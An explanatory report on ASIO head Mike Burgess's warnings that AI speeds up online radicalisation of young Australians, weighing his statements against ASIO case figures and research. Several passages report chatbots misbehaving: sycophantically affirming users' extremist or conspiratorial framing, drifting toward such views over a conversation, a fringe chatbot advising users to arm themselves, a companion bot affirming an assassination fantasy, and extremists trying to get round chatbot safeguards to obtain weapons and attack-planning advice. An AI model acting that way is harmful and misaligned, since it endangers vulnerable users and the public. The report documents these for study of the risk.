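# Mike Burgess's warnings that AI speeds up the online radicalisation of young Australians

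## What Burgess has said about AI and radicalisation

Mike Burgess is Australia's Director-General of Security and has run the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the country's domestic security service, since September 2019. Before that he worked for decades in intelligence, security and technology, in government and in business, including making and breaking codes, according to the biography published with the Lowy Institute's *2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025). The government reappointed him in 2024, and Intelligence Online's *Mike Burgess, indétrônable gardien du temple d'une sécurité australienne sous tension* (2026) describes a second term with little rest. Since 2024 he has warned publicly that artificial intelligence will probably speed up radicalisation, the process by which a person comes to support or use violence for a political, religious or ideological cause.

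ASIO investigates, but it "cannot arrest or charge anyone" (Burgess, 2024, *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024*). Police, chiefly the Australian Federal Police (AFP), make the arrests and lay the charges in terrorism cases. The law limits ASIO to seven "heads of security". *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025* (Burgess, 2025) lists them as espionage, foreign interference, politically motivated violence, the promotion of communal violence, sabotage, attacks on the defence system and serious threats to border integrity. Terrorism comes under politically motivated violence. Radicalisation is not one of the seven, but it concerns ASIO because it can lead to politically motivated violence.

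Burgess has described these threats to the public once a year since 2020 in a speech called the Annual Threat Assessment. Earlier heads of ASIO rarely spoke outside closed briefings, according to The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026). He delivers the speech at ASIO's headquarters in Canberra to ministers, members of parliament, diplomats and police chiefs, and the press reports it. The speech gives the public ASIO's conclusions and a few disguised cases, but not the intelligence behind them, so it matters a lot whether Burgess says that ASIO has seen something, assesses it or thinks it likely.

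### The statements in order

Burgess did not mention AI, minors or young people online in his assessment of 28 February 2024. Espionage and foreign interference had overtaken terrorism as ASIO's main concern, and the terrorism threat level stood at "possible". He did discuss radicalisation, describing extremists who mixed ideologies in a "choose your own adventure" fashion, white nationalist groups intent on recruiting, and lone actors who might strike without warning.

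Eight weeks later, on 24 April, Burgess (2024) spoke at the National Press Club in Canberra alongside Reece Kershaw, then the AFP's commissioner. His main subject was encryption, but he started with AI, which he called "HOT", meaning equal parts hype, opportunity and threat. He said the hype was the gap between what the technology could do and what its promoters claimed. The opportunity was productivity, and the threat was that people who meant Australia harm would become more productive too. He said ASIO assessed that AI would allow "a step change in adversary capability".

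He then said that ASIO knew of extremists outside Australia who were already asking a commercially available AI program for advice on building weapons and planning attacks, and who tried to get round the program's safeguards when it refused. Immediately afterwards, he predicted that "AI is likely to make radicalisation easier and faster."

The second claim is nine words long, and he did not expand on it. He did not explain how this would happen, beyond remarking that the internet is the most potent incubator of extremism. He did not mention age, children or teenagers in the speech. He then turned to espionage, where he was more specific, predicting that AI would let foreign services replace their clumsy standard approaches with ones tailored to each target.

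Burgess made the link to young people in the second half of 2024. ASIO raised the terrorism threat level to "probable" in August, and the federal government was preparing a minimum age for social media when the governments of South Australia and New South Wales held a Social Media Summit in Adelaide. Burgess spoke there on 11 October. According to *Protect children from online hellholes, spy chief urges*, a report by the national newswire AAP, he called the internet the world's most potent incubator of extremism and social media its most potent accelerator. When a person engages with extremist material, he said, the platform's algorithm recommends more of it, "and potentially more extreme extremist material". He expected AI to "augment the incubation and accelerate the acceleration".

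In *Social media fuelling youth radicalisation in Australia*, published in Singapore's *Straits Times*, Pearlman (2024) reported the same expectation, that AI was "set to worsen" a problem that already involved attackers and alleged plotters as young as 14. The forecast had hardly changed since April, but an audience gathered to discuss children and social media now heard it as a warning about children.

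Burgess made that connection explicit in the assessment of 19 February 2025. He devoted the speech to the future and declassified parts of ASIO's security outlook to 2030. He said that a Futures Team had produced the outlook from classified intelligence, open sources, expert consultation and structured analytical techniques, and that such work charts broad trends and does not predict particular events. He said that people who have spent all their formative years online are reaching an age at which they are vulnerable to radicalisation, and that for some of them the online world will shape identity and a sense of what is normal more than the physical world does. "If technology continues its current trajectory", he said, extremist material will be easier to find, and "AI-fuelled algorithms" will make it easier for the material to find "vulnerable adolescent minds".

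This is his most specific statement on the subject. He names a technology and a group of people, and he gives a mechanism, which is that the teenager no longer has to go looking. He also adds a condition that was missing from his Press Club sentence. He mentioned AI twice more that evening, as an aid to foreign espionage and interference and as a source of disinformation and deepfakes, but neither remark was about radicalisation.

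Burgess returned to the theme on 4 November 2025 in the annual lecture of the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney. He spoke about social cohesion and those who damage it, from aggrieved individuals to hostile states. The passage on technology lasted 52 seconds, by the Lowy Institute's timings. Shvets and Scherer report in *Australia's spy boss warned of a Russian threat*, a feature for the broadcaster SBS, that he was worried about AI's potential to push both online radicalisation and disinformation "to entirely new levels".

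At the Press Club in April 2024, Burgess said AI was "likely" to make radicalisation easier and faster. In his November 2025 lecture he described a much larger effect, but said only that AI had the "potential" to cause it. The lecture is therefore not a firmer finding, despite its more dramatic wording. According to Reuters' *Australian spy chief says 'state sanctioned trolls' sowing social discord* (2025), Burgess also said that algorithms were accelerating extremism and raising the risk of violence, but that people create the content and decide to act on it.

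### Two technologies under one name

Burgess uses "AI" for two different things without saying when he switches between them. One is the recommendation algorithm, which is software, often built with machine learning, that chooses what a platform shows each user next. It selects from material somebody has already posted, whether or not the user asked for anything. The other is generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. A chatbot is a generative system that a person converses with. It composes new material for that person, usually in answer to a question, and can continue the conversation for as long as they like.

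Some of Burgess's statements are clearly about either recommendation systems or generative AI. His Adelaide account of users being led from one extreme video or post to a worse one is about recommendation, although in the remarks AAP quotes he calls the software "the algorithm", not AI. His February 2025 reference to "AI-fuelled algorithms" is also about recommendation. The extremists who asked a commercial program for help with weapons were using generative AI, which is also used to make deepfakes.

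It is harder to tell which technology Burgess means in his three best-known phrases. "Easier and faster" comes directly after the remark about extremists questioning a commercial program, which suggests generative AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Extremism and the online environment*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry's report, presents it that way, quoting the sentence immediately below a figure on terrorist uses of generative AI. But Burgess introduced the sentence by recalling what he had said about the internet as an incubator, and that covers far more than chatbots. The Adelaide phrase about incubation and acceleration could refer to either technology or both. "Entirely new levels" probably refers mainly to generative AI, because it pairs radicalisation with disinformation, but the Lowy Institute's summary of that passage connects AI only with disinformation.

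The ambiguity matters because the two readings are different warnings. Recommendation algorithms had been choosing what people saw for years before Burgess spoke at the Press Club. If he means them, he is warning that a familiar problem will get worse as the software improves, and the word "AI" adds little to the older complaint about social media. If he means chatbots and synthetic propaganda, he is describing a new route into extremism. The one statement in which Burgess spells out how AI might reach an adolescent is about feeds, although a listener in late 2026 who hears "AI" and "teenagers" in one sentence will most likely picture a chatbot. In the two official texts that discuss AI and radicalisation, from April 2024 and February 2025, he does not describe a chatbot drawing a young person towards violence.

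### What he has observed and what he expects

Burgess has reported one concrete observation about extremists and AI, which is that extremists outside Australia tried to get a commercial program to help them with weapons and attack plans. He did not give their ages or say whether the program told them anything useful. The observation is evidence that violent people will try to use AI to become more capable, which is a serious matter. But these people were already extremists, so it has no direct bearing on how anyone becomes violent.

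Burgess has also reported a good deal about radicalisation that does not involve AI, or does not clearly involve it. He says his view of the internet and social media is based on "what I see at ASIO". In 2025 he said radicalisation was already happening faster and could now take days and weeks, but he mentioned this alongside self-radicalisation and blended beliefs and did not attribute it to AI. In Adelaide he said users can get from mainstream to extreme content "in just a few clicks", a claim he credited to unnamed studies and not to ASIO's investigations.

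Burgess's statements linking AI to radicalisation are all forecasts of what AI is likely to do, would do, will do if a trend continues, or has the potential to do. He has been fairly open about this. At the Press Club he said that ASIO was "tracking and monitoring all these likelihoods". In February 2025 he went through ASIO's past caseload of minors, told the audience "That's the picture looking back", and only then asked what the future would look like and brought in AI. Citing him as having found that AI is radicalising young Australians therefore overstates what he said.

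In October 2024 Burgess said recommendation algorithms were already steering people towards worse material. Four months later he described "AI-fuelled algorithms" that reach vulnerable adolescents as something to expect by 2030. The statements are consistent if he means that better algorithms will strengthen an existing effect. In that case AI's contribution is the difference between today's feed and a future one, and he has not said how large he expects that difference to be.

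In the 2025 assessment, Burgess conceded that ASIO's forecasts "are not always 100% right", then listed several that he said had been correct, including early warnings about nationalist and racist extremism, the radicalisation of the young and a rise in politically motivated violence. This record deserves some weight in judging ASIO's forecasts, although the agency chose the examples itself and included no misses. The listed forecasts are also about trends, while the claim about AI is about a cause. Even if ASIO is right that more teenagers will radicalise, and faster, the part that AI plays would remain an open question.

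### The assessment of June 2026

Burgess gave his seventh assessment on 24 June 2026, six months after gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Gunaratna (2026) reproduced the speech for a Sri Lankan news site in *The changing Australian threat landscape*. The official notice on the intelligence agencies' shared website, *Director-General of Security Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (National Intelligence Community, 2026), summarises the speech in two sentences, mentioning terrorism, sabotage, espionage and foreign interference but not AI or young people. The reproduced text is therefore second-hand, but it contains the phrases that Renju Jose of Reuters quoted the next day.

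In that text Burgess blames social media for "amplifying and accelerating grievance narratives", eroding trust in institutions and creating a permissive environment for violence. He says people now often radicalise alone, under the influence of strangers online, increasingly within weeks and all too often as minors. He mentions AI once, near the end, as one of the new tools that ASIO is "aggressively adopting". He had already told the Press Club two years earlier that ASIO had used AI for several years to find patterns in large amounts of data.

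The omission is more striking because Burgess went back to his 2025 outlook in the same speech. He recalled his forecast that by 2030 the threats facing Australia would be more "dynamic, diverse and degraded", and said, "Unfortunately, we are already there." He did not say whether ASIO had also seen what the outlook forecast about AI-fuelled algorithms begin to come true. This does not necessarily mean he had dropped the idea. He told the audience that the royal commission and the court case over Bondi constrained what he could say, and he gave much of the speech to Iran, cyber sabotage and spying on defence projects.

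ASIO returned to algorithms four months later, in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into radicalisation. AAP's *Scrutiny on social media for fanning political violence* (2026) reports that the submission repeats the June language about social media almost word for word, and adds that algorithms shorten the path to radicalisation by keeping users in an echo chamber without alternative viewpoints. ASIO wrote this in the present tense, describing how mainstream platforms already work.

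## What ASIO's cases involving teenagers show

Burgess bases his concern about young people on ASIO's counter-terrorism cases. Since 2022 he has said publicly several times what share of those cases involves people under 18, but he has seldom said how many people that is. He has also used different totals to calculate the share.

| Period | Share involving minors | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| "A few years" before 2022 | 2 to 3 per cent | New counter-terrorism investigations |
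| 2021 | About 15 per cent | New counter-terrorism investigations |
| End of 2021 | More than half | Priority counter-terrorism investigations, averaged by week |
| The pandemic, recalled in October 2024 | About 50 per cent ("teenagers") | Counter-terrorism caseload |
| October 2024 | About 20 per cent | Priority counter-terrorism cases |
| 2024, recalled in February 2025 | "Almost all" | Potential terrorist matters investigated that year |

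The figures up to the end of 2021 come from Burgess's February 2022 assessment, which The Strategist's *ASIO chief flags alarming increase in children lured to extremism* (2022) quotes at length. Lai, writing for the Parliamentary Library, gives the same two shares for 2021. Burgess gave both October 2024 figures at the Adelaide summit, according to the Government of South Australia's *The social dilemma*. The phrase "almost all" comes from his 2025 assessment.

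In 2021, minors made up about 15 per cent of ASIO's new investigations and more than half of its priority ones. Both figures can be true, because ASIO treats only some investigations as priorities, and cases involving minors evidently became priorities more often. The 2024 figure of 20 per cent also covers priority cases, so it is sounder to compare it with the 2021 priority figure, which shows a fall, than with the 15 per cent, which would show a rise. The "caseload" figure Burgess recalled in Adelaide is probably the 2021 priority figure with the word "priority" left out. He said himself that the numbers fell once Covid restrictions ended. The "disturbing resurgence" he described in 2024 was a rise from a low point that he did not quantify.

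The pandemic peak in minors' share of cases also partly reflects a smaller total caseload. ASIO (2022) said in its 2021–22 annual report that its overall counter-terrorism caseload was moderating while the number of minors in its investigations rose. The smaller total would have raised minors' share even if their number had stayed the same, so the jump to half overstates the growth in teenage cases.

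The gap was wider still in 2024, when minors featured in about a fifth of priority cases but in almost all "potential terrorist matters". These matters seem to be attacks, disrupted plots and incidents that might have been terrorism, and there are few of them. In *National Terrorism Threat Level*, the August statement that raised the level, Burgess (2024) counted eight attacks or disruptions in four months. Fewer than half of the 2024 matters were religiously motivated, whereas religiously motivated extremism made up most of ASIO's general caseload in the year to June 2024 (ASIO, 2024). Sunni violent extremism still made up most of the caseload in September 2026, according to The Nightly's *ASIO reveals 16 disrupted terror threats since Bondi shootings*.

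If both 2024 figures are right, minors were heavily over-represented in the cases that came closest to violence. This is the strongest support for Burgess's concern in the casework. Teenagers could be readier than adults to act on extremist beliefs, they could be worse at hiding their plans, or police could be stepping in sooner when the suspect is a child. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

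Loose wording makes the figures more confusing. In August 2024, InDaily's *No early social media enforcement a ‘mistake’ amid terror concerns* (2024) reported that half of ASIO's current cases involved minors, but two months later Burgess put the share at 20 per cent. By December he was applying the 20 per cent to "young people", according to Reuters' *Young people involved in one-fifth of Australian terrorism cases, intelligence chief says* (Needham, 2024). He added that a young person was the alleged perpetrator in every attack, disruption and suspected incident that year. The alleged perpetrators in the eight cases he had counted in August were aged 14 to 21, so "young people" included at least one adult.

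An AFP officer told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that the force had taken "operational activity" against 27 people aged 17 or under and that 60 per cent of them faced charges, according to The New Daily's *Spy boss warns of young Australians falling prey to internet extremists*. The charges ranged from possessing extremist material to committing a terrorist act, and some were for drug or firearm offences. By December the AFP had investigated 35 people in that age group since 2020, or about seven a year, Needham reports. In the speech that Gunaratna reproduced, Burgess said ASIO had dealt with more than 40 priority counter-terrorism cases in one randomly chosen week. If the 2024 share still held, about eight of those would have involved minors. With numbers this small, a few cases can change a percentage considerably.

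### The review of cases since 2013

In February 2025, Burgess released some results from a review of ASIO's counter-terrorism caseload since 2013, which he hoped would help researchers, psychologists and social workers recognise radicalisation. The median age at which ASIO first investigated minors was 15. About 85 per cent of these minors were male, and fewer than 17 per cent of them were born overseas.

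The birthplace figure is the most informative. Those born overseas had a median age of four and a half when they arrived, so most of the group grew up in Australia, and any explanation of their radicalisation has to start with their lives there, online or off. The median age is weaker evidence than it seems for Burgess's claim that "the young are getting younger", because he gave no earlier median and a group that excludes everyone over 17 will usually have a median in the mid-teens. His anecdotes do suggest that the ages are falling. In his 2020 speech, published by The Strategist as *ASIO director-general's annual threat assessment* (2020), he spoke of extremists trying to recruit children of 13 or 14, and by 2025 he was describing 12-year-olds. But lethal violence by teenagers is not new. Gunaratna lists a 15-year-old who shot dead a police accountant in Parramatta, in western Sydney,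 in October 2015.

Burgess did not say what the review found about how these minors first came across extremist material, so the results he released do not show whether software led them to it. He said that many of them had no "clear or coherent ideology" and were simply drawn to violence. That does not fit well with the word "radicalisation", which implies commitment to a cause, or with his own definition of terrorism as violence meant to advance one. ASIO also noted mental health factors in many of the five attacks, disruptions and suspected incidents between April and June 2024, all of which involved young people. Some of these teenagers may have more in common with school shooters than with members of a terrorist movement. The amount of violence they see in a feed or chat room may matter more to them than any political argument they find there.

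### The individual cases

Burgess has illustrated the figures with brief, anonymous cases. In 2025 he mentioned a 12-year-old who allegedly wanted to blow up a place of worship, and a 17-year-old who allegedly watched Nazi and Ku Klux Klan videos and scrawled an antisemitic threat on a classroom wall. Another 12-year-old, a self-professed neo-Nazi who allegedly planned a school shooting, was American and so does not belong in a count of young Australians, but the case is good evidence of ASIO's reach. ASIO's undercover online officers found the child on a popular social networking site. The child talked about livestreaming the shooting and then moving on to a church, synagogue or mosque. ASIO alerted its American counterpart, which Burgess said was able to prevent a potential massacre.

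Two of the cases Burgess described in June 2026 from a randomly chosen week also involved minors. By his account, a 17-year-old had a bomb-making manual and was looking for a place to attack in support of Islamic State, and a 15-year-old with a mixture of nationalist, racist and violent Christian beliefs wanted to blow up a school. He did not mention AI in connection with any of these young people, and he said very little about how they came to their views.

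The more detailed accounts point mainly to the influence of other people. In 2022 Burgess described young ringleaders, some of them operating in schools, who won over lonely or troubled associates with attention and flattery, then bullied them and showed them increasingly violent propaganda. Needham describes two Australian cases from a paper by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. A 14-year-old with nationalist and racist views used a Snapchat account to plan an attack. A 16-year-old with few friends offline belonged to a local and international network, shared material calling for attacks on non-Caucasian people, and urged others to prepare for a race war. The 16-year-old received an 18-month sentence.

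Kershaw, the AFP's commissioner, said at the time that police were finding the same propaganda videos in unrelated investigations, which suggested links across Discord, Telegram and TikTok. This pattern fits teenagers sharing popular material, or a recommendation algorithm promoting it to many of them, better than it fits a chatbot composing something new for each user.

ASIO has said a little more about the stabbing at Christ the Good Shepherd Church in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley on 15 April 2024. A 16-year-old allegedly attacked a bishop and parishioners, and Gunaratna describes the teenager as inspired by Islamism. In the introduction to its annual report, ASIO says it worked with police to find out whether anyone else posed a threat and "quickly discovered a network of young men in Sydney", which police then disrupted. Burgess later said the internet was a factor in every one of the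 recent cases, "albeit to different degrees and in different ways", and Wakeley should be among them, given its date. But ASIO does not say how the young men in the network met, which could have been at school or through family as well as online.

In its account of Wakeley, ASIO does not mention AI or what the accused had been watching. Evidence tested in court could answer questions about both better than an agency's summary. ASIO's closest reference is a general remark in the introduction that younger Australians are particularly susceptible to extremist influences on social media, "aided by algorithmic content generation". The phrase could refer to algorithms that recommend content or to synthetic material, and ASIO does not tie it to Wakeley or any other case.

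### "Days and weeks rather than months and years"

Burgess said in 2025 that radicalisation can now take days and weeks. He had said almost the same about young people in February 2022, The Strategist reports, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots like ChatGPT therefore cannot explain the speed he described in 2022, although recommendation algorithms might. In June 2026 he said that people were "increasingly" radicalising "in weeks". His remarks show no further acceleration as chatbots spread, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

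It is also unclear which period Burgess means. It could run from a teenager's first contact with extremist material to accepting the ideas, from accepting them to being willing to use violence, or from that point to an attack. In August 2024, under the label "the acceleration of radicalisation", Burgess described people "moving to violence with little or no warning, and little or no planning". That concerns the final stage, or perhaps only the time ASIO has to react. By this measure, someone who absorbed propaganda for two years and then attacked on impulse would be a fast case, even though the whole process since first contact was slow.

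The start of a teenager's radicalisation is harder to date than the end. Almost all the people in the 2024 cases were unknown to ASIO and the police, so investigators presumably had to reconstruct their histories afterwards. According to AAP, Burgess told the Adelaide summit that online radicalisation can produce few outward signs. Some teenagers who appear to have changed within weeks may have begun to radicalise long before anyone noticed.

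The claim is still plausible. Burgess was comparing today's cases with those from the height of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, when relatives or associates often influenced a recruit over a long period. ASIO investigated people in both eras. To check the comparison, an outsider would need the dates of first contact, first support for violence and any attack, in enough cases from each era to work out a typical duration. Burgess gave no such dates or durations in 2025 or 2026. However, "can take" means only that some cases move this fast, which a few court files could confirm.

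### Criticism and secrecy

Criticism of the reasoning in ASIO's assessments predates the warning about AI. In March 2024 Greg Austin, an adjunct professor, criticised Burgess's speech of that year in the University of Technology Sydney's *Over-emphasising some things, underplaying others* (2024). He asked how an unnamed country's spies could be a greater danger than terrorists if, as Burgess said, ASIO had already defeated those spies. He also thought ASIO was playing down right-wing extremism, and warned that the information Burgess has to leave out may distort public understanding. Austin praised Burgess's openness and was not writing about minors, but his point about omissions also applies to percentages published without totals. In August 2024 ASIO made politically motivated violence a principal concern alongside espionage and foreign interference.

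Scoop's *The ASIO Astrologers*, an opinion piece from August 2024, is more dismissive, calling the teenager who becomes a terrorist threat through too much scrolling "an old ASIO favourite". Burgess had been giving versions of this warning since 2020, but the alleged attacks and plots of 2024 make the threat hard to dismiss.

The Bondi attack raised a different doubt, about ASIO's judgement of individuals. ASIO says it assessed in 2019 that Naveed Akram, whom police have charged over the attack, did not adhere to violent extremism or intend to engage in it "at that time". Pearls and Irritations' *ASIO fails to gag the ABC*, also an opinion piece, argues that this assessment was right if it concerned only 2019 but more doubtful if it was a judgement about later years. ASIO said the court case and the royal commission limited what it could say in reply.

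Burgess gave his general reasons for secrecy in 2020. He said disclosure could expose ASIO's capabilities or endanger its officers and the people they protect. He said confidentiality also protects the reputations of innocent people, because some inquiries find no threat. He pointed to oversight by parliamentary committees and by the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, a watchdog with powers close to those of a royal commission.

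These are good reasons for withholding names and methods, especially when the suspect is a child. But the Inspector-General mainly checks whether ASIO acts lawfully and properly, not whether it has described a trend correctly. Secrecy also does not seem to rule out publishing a yearly count of minors under a fixed definition, since Burgess has already disclosed their median age, the proportion who are male and the number of priority cases in a single week.

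## Whether AI makes radicalisation easier and faster

ASIO has not published how its teenage suspects first came across extremist material, so most evidence about AI's role has to come from research on the technologies themselves. AI could speed up radicalisation by recommending extremist material, making it cheaper to produce, or drawing people in through conversation.

### Recommendation algorithms

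When a teenager watches a video to the end or replays it, a recommendation algorithm treats this as a sign of interest. It then ranks other material that held the attention of people with similar histories higher in the feed, and uses the teenager's reaction to choose what comes next. This process can promote extremism even if the algorithm is designed only to keep people watching. According to the Parliament of Australia chapter, the researcher Imogen Richards told a Senate inquiry that favouring whatever keeps people watching often means promoting extreme content.

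Research on YouTube largely supports Burgess's claim in Adelaide that engaging with extremist material brings more of it. It gives less support to the remark, quoted by AAP, that extreme content is "just a few clicks" away.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System*, ran 100,000 automated accounts, gave each a political leaning through the videos it watched, and then followed the recommendations. The accounts were recommended videos that matched their leaning, but the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed them. The share from conspiracy, "alt-right" and similar channels rose to at most 2.5 per cent, though more than a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation. The algorithm can therefore lead from mainstream to fringe videos in a few steps, but it seldom recommends fringe videos.

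Unlike automated accounts, which click as programmed, people can ignore what a platform offers. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 American adults in 2020 and surveyed their attitudes. A small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment accounted for most views of extremist channels. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such videos and rarely followed them. The researchers suggested that changes YouTube made in 2019 might partly explain this.

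These results weaken the popular idea that ordinary viewers drift into extremism by accident, but they don't establish whether Burgess is right about young Australians. They describe one platform several years ago, and the browsing data come from adults. A teenager on a short-video app doesn't have to click, because the next video plays automatically. Terrorism is also so rare that a survey of about a thousand people could easily miss a route that leads one person in 100,000 to violence. The heavy viewers in the 2020 study, who were already resentful and already subscribed, are also the people a security service would worry about most.

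The Australian Federal Police also say that some young people who fear being judged for asking about polarising issues search for answers online, and often spiral into hateful or misogynistic echo chambers. A witness from the Counter Extremism Project, a group that tracks extremist propaganda, told the Senate inquiry that Telegram remained the most critical app for sharing it. Telegram is mainly a messaging service where people usually join channels by choice or through a link, so recommendation feeds have less influence there.

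The Australian Institute of Criminology told the same inquiry that as many as 60 per cent of violent extremist offenders either radicalise mainly online or have significant online influences. That figure includes influence from friends in group chats as well as from videos in feeds, so it cannot measure the effect of algorithms. Overall, the evidence suggests that recommendation algorithms can speed up the radicalisation of a teenager who is already interested in extremism, but there is much less evidence that they create that interest.

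### AI-generated propaganda

Generative AI lets one propagandist do work that once took a team, such as turning a single image or video into many versions, translating a speech, or adapting a message for several audiences. If more propaganda then reaches more people in a form that appeals to them, some may radicalise who otherwise would not have, and others may radicalise sooner.

In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorist use of the internet, reported on more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist sources. It judged the risk of widespread adoption to be low then, but expected the threat to grow in the medium to long term. Wells (2024) also found relatively few signs of terrorists using AI in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, and thought this unsurprising because the tools had been widely available for such a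 short time.

Later accounts describe a wider range of uses. Tech Against Terrorism says extremists use generative AI mainly to speed up production of content they were already making, and that some now write guides to using language models. By July 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, could list documented cases of propaganda, translation, synthetic media and automated disinformation. Adoption has probably grown since 2023, but these accounts include no later count to compare with the original 5,000, and they do not show how many people saw the material or changed their minds because of it.

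AI could plausibly have a large effect. The Australian Institute of Criminology told the Senate inquiry that online propaganda persuades better than offline material because it is varied, plentiful, well produced and constantly updated. AI makes all of those qualities easier to achieve. But a teenager who wants extremist material in English already has more than anyone could watch. Footage of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks still circulates despite years of efforts to remove it. AI-generated videos may add little to that supply unless they suit a particular viewer much better than existing ones.

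AI may matter more because it lets people who view extremist material also produce it. In *AFP Commissioner Statement on Funding of Counter-Terrorism Online Centre*, Krissy Barrett, the AFP's commissioner, said that too many young people are desensitised to violence by what they have been "viewing or creating online". A 14-year-old with no design skills can use an image generator to contribute to an extremist group, and contributing may strengthen the teenager's attachment to it. This is plausible, but Barrett did not say how much of what young people create involves AI.

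### Chatbots

A chatbot could move someone towards violence without showing them any propaganda. For example, a lonely or angry teenager might bring up a grievance in private. The chatbot agrees, partly because developers train these systems on what users like. This tendency to agree is known as sycophancy. The teenager returns with a stronger version of the complaint, and the chatbot builds on it. Nobody else is there to object, as a friend or a stranger in a comment thread might.

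*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested how far chatbots would go along with this. ISD published the study in July with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute. It covered seven general-purpose chatbots and three "companions" designed for friendship or intimacy. Two analysts posed as users in separate conversations, starting with the same two scripted prompts and then improvising from a guide. The conversations dealt with antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and the supposed user was curious, already convinced or wanting to act. Each conversation ran for up to ten prompts, and together they produced about 1,800 responses. The analysts scored each response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk), with 4 meaning that the chatbot clearly reinforced harmful beliefs or hostility.

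| Chatbot | Type | Average risk score | Responses scored 4 or higher, of about 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| Llama, through Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
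| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Arya | General-purpose, fringe | 4.2 | 162 |

Arya belongs to Gab, a social platform popular with far-right extremists, and it produced three times as many high-risk responses as the other nine chatbots combined. Among those nine, about one response in 30 was high-risk, and more than half challenged or redirected the user. The companion chatbots did worse than the general-purpose systems. Nomi and Replika most often affirmed what the user said without questioning it.

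The results for curious users bear most directly on Burgess's warning because they concern people at the start of radicalisation. Excluding Arya, a quarter of the responses to curious users affirmed their framing uncritically, compared with 14 per cent for users who were already convinced and 20 per cent for those who wanted to act. A teenager testing an idea for the first time may therefore meet less resistance than a committed extremist.

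The average risk score also rose during conversations, from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth, again excluding Arya. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations it adopted views it had rejected at the start. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes it as saying, after ten exchanges, "I will no longer defend feminism."

Part of this drift may come from the method. The researchers asked the analysts to press harder wherever a chatbot validated a harmful idea, so the later prompts were sometimes tougher than the early ones. They also gave the companions "edgy", loyal and non-judgemental personalities. Real users can do the same, but a companion with other settings might have agreed less. An average of 2.1 is still in the study's low-risk range.

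Dukić and colleagues report that validating conspiracy theories was the most common harm, appearing in 121 of the 216 high-risk responses, but one chatbot, Arya, produced 104 of those. Among the other nine chatbots, encouraging political action, which includes lawful protest, was about as common as validating conspiracy theories. The researchers also say that none of the chatbots encouraged violence, and that even Arya argued against it. That is hard to reconcile with some of Arya's advice. Tech and Social Cohesion quotes it telling a user "Arm your household now" and proposing a patrol of "trusted White men".

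Arya resembles what Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has called the "terrorist chatbot". Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, describes this as a system that extremists build deliberately to win users over to their beliefs. Dukić and colleagues cite Hall's view that mainstream chatbots may pose the greater risk because many more people use them. Both concerns could be valid, because a rare failure in a product with hundreds of millions of users can affect more people than a constant failure in a small one, but the people who choose Arya may already be closer to extremism.

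The study's main limitation is that it measured what chatbots write, not how it affects readers. The users were adult analysts playing a part, so their own beliefs were not being tested. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects such conversations to real-world action.

#### Cases of violence

The clearest case of a chatbot encouraging a young attacker comes from Britain. Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had come to see his "girlfriend", a Replika chatbot, as an angelic being guiding his destiny. Dukić and colleagues say the chatbot affirmed this fantasy without explicitly advocating terrorism. Chail had joined Replika only about three weeks before the attack, though they describe the relationship as prolonged. Prosecutors said he had earlier applied for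 military and police jobs to get close to the royal family, so the chatbot probably did not give him the idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve.

Other cases give less evidence of how anyone became violent. Dukić and colleagues mention a mass stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, as examples of people using AI to explore plans or targets. Burgess has reported that extremists also try to get round chatbots' refusals. In Canada, OpenAI blocked a person's ChatGPT account over violent activity but did not tell the police. Months later, in February 2026, that person carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. These are serious failures or misuses, but they don't show that a chatbot radicalised anyone, and none of the attacks happened in Australia.

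#### Experiments in changing beliefs

Talking to AI can also weaken conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. One group then discussed their theories with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against them, while a control group talked to the chatbot about something else. After three rounds, the first group's belief in their theories had fallen by about 20 per cent on average, and the fall was still there two months later.

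*Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of reduction in conspiracy beliefs among 955 people. The reduction did not differ significantly between participants who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments caused it.

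A later experiment makes these findings less reassuring. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot, with its safeguards removed, raised belief when told to argue for the theory as effectively as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The standard version gave similar results.

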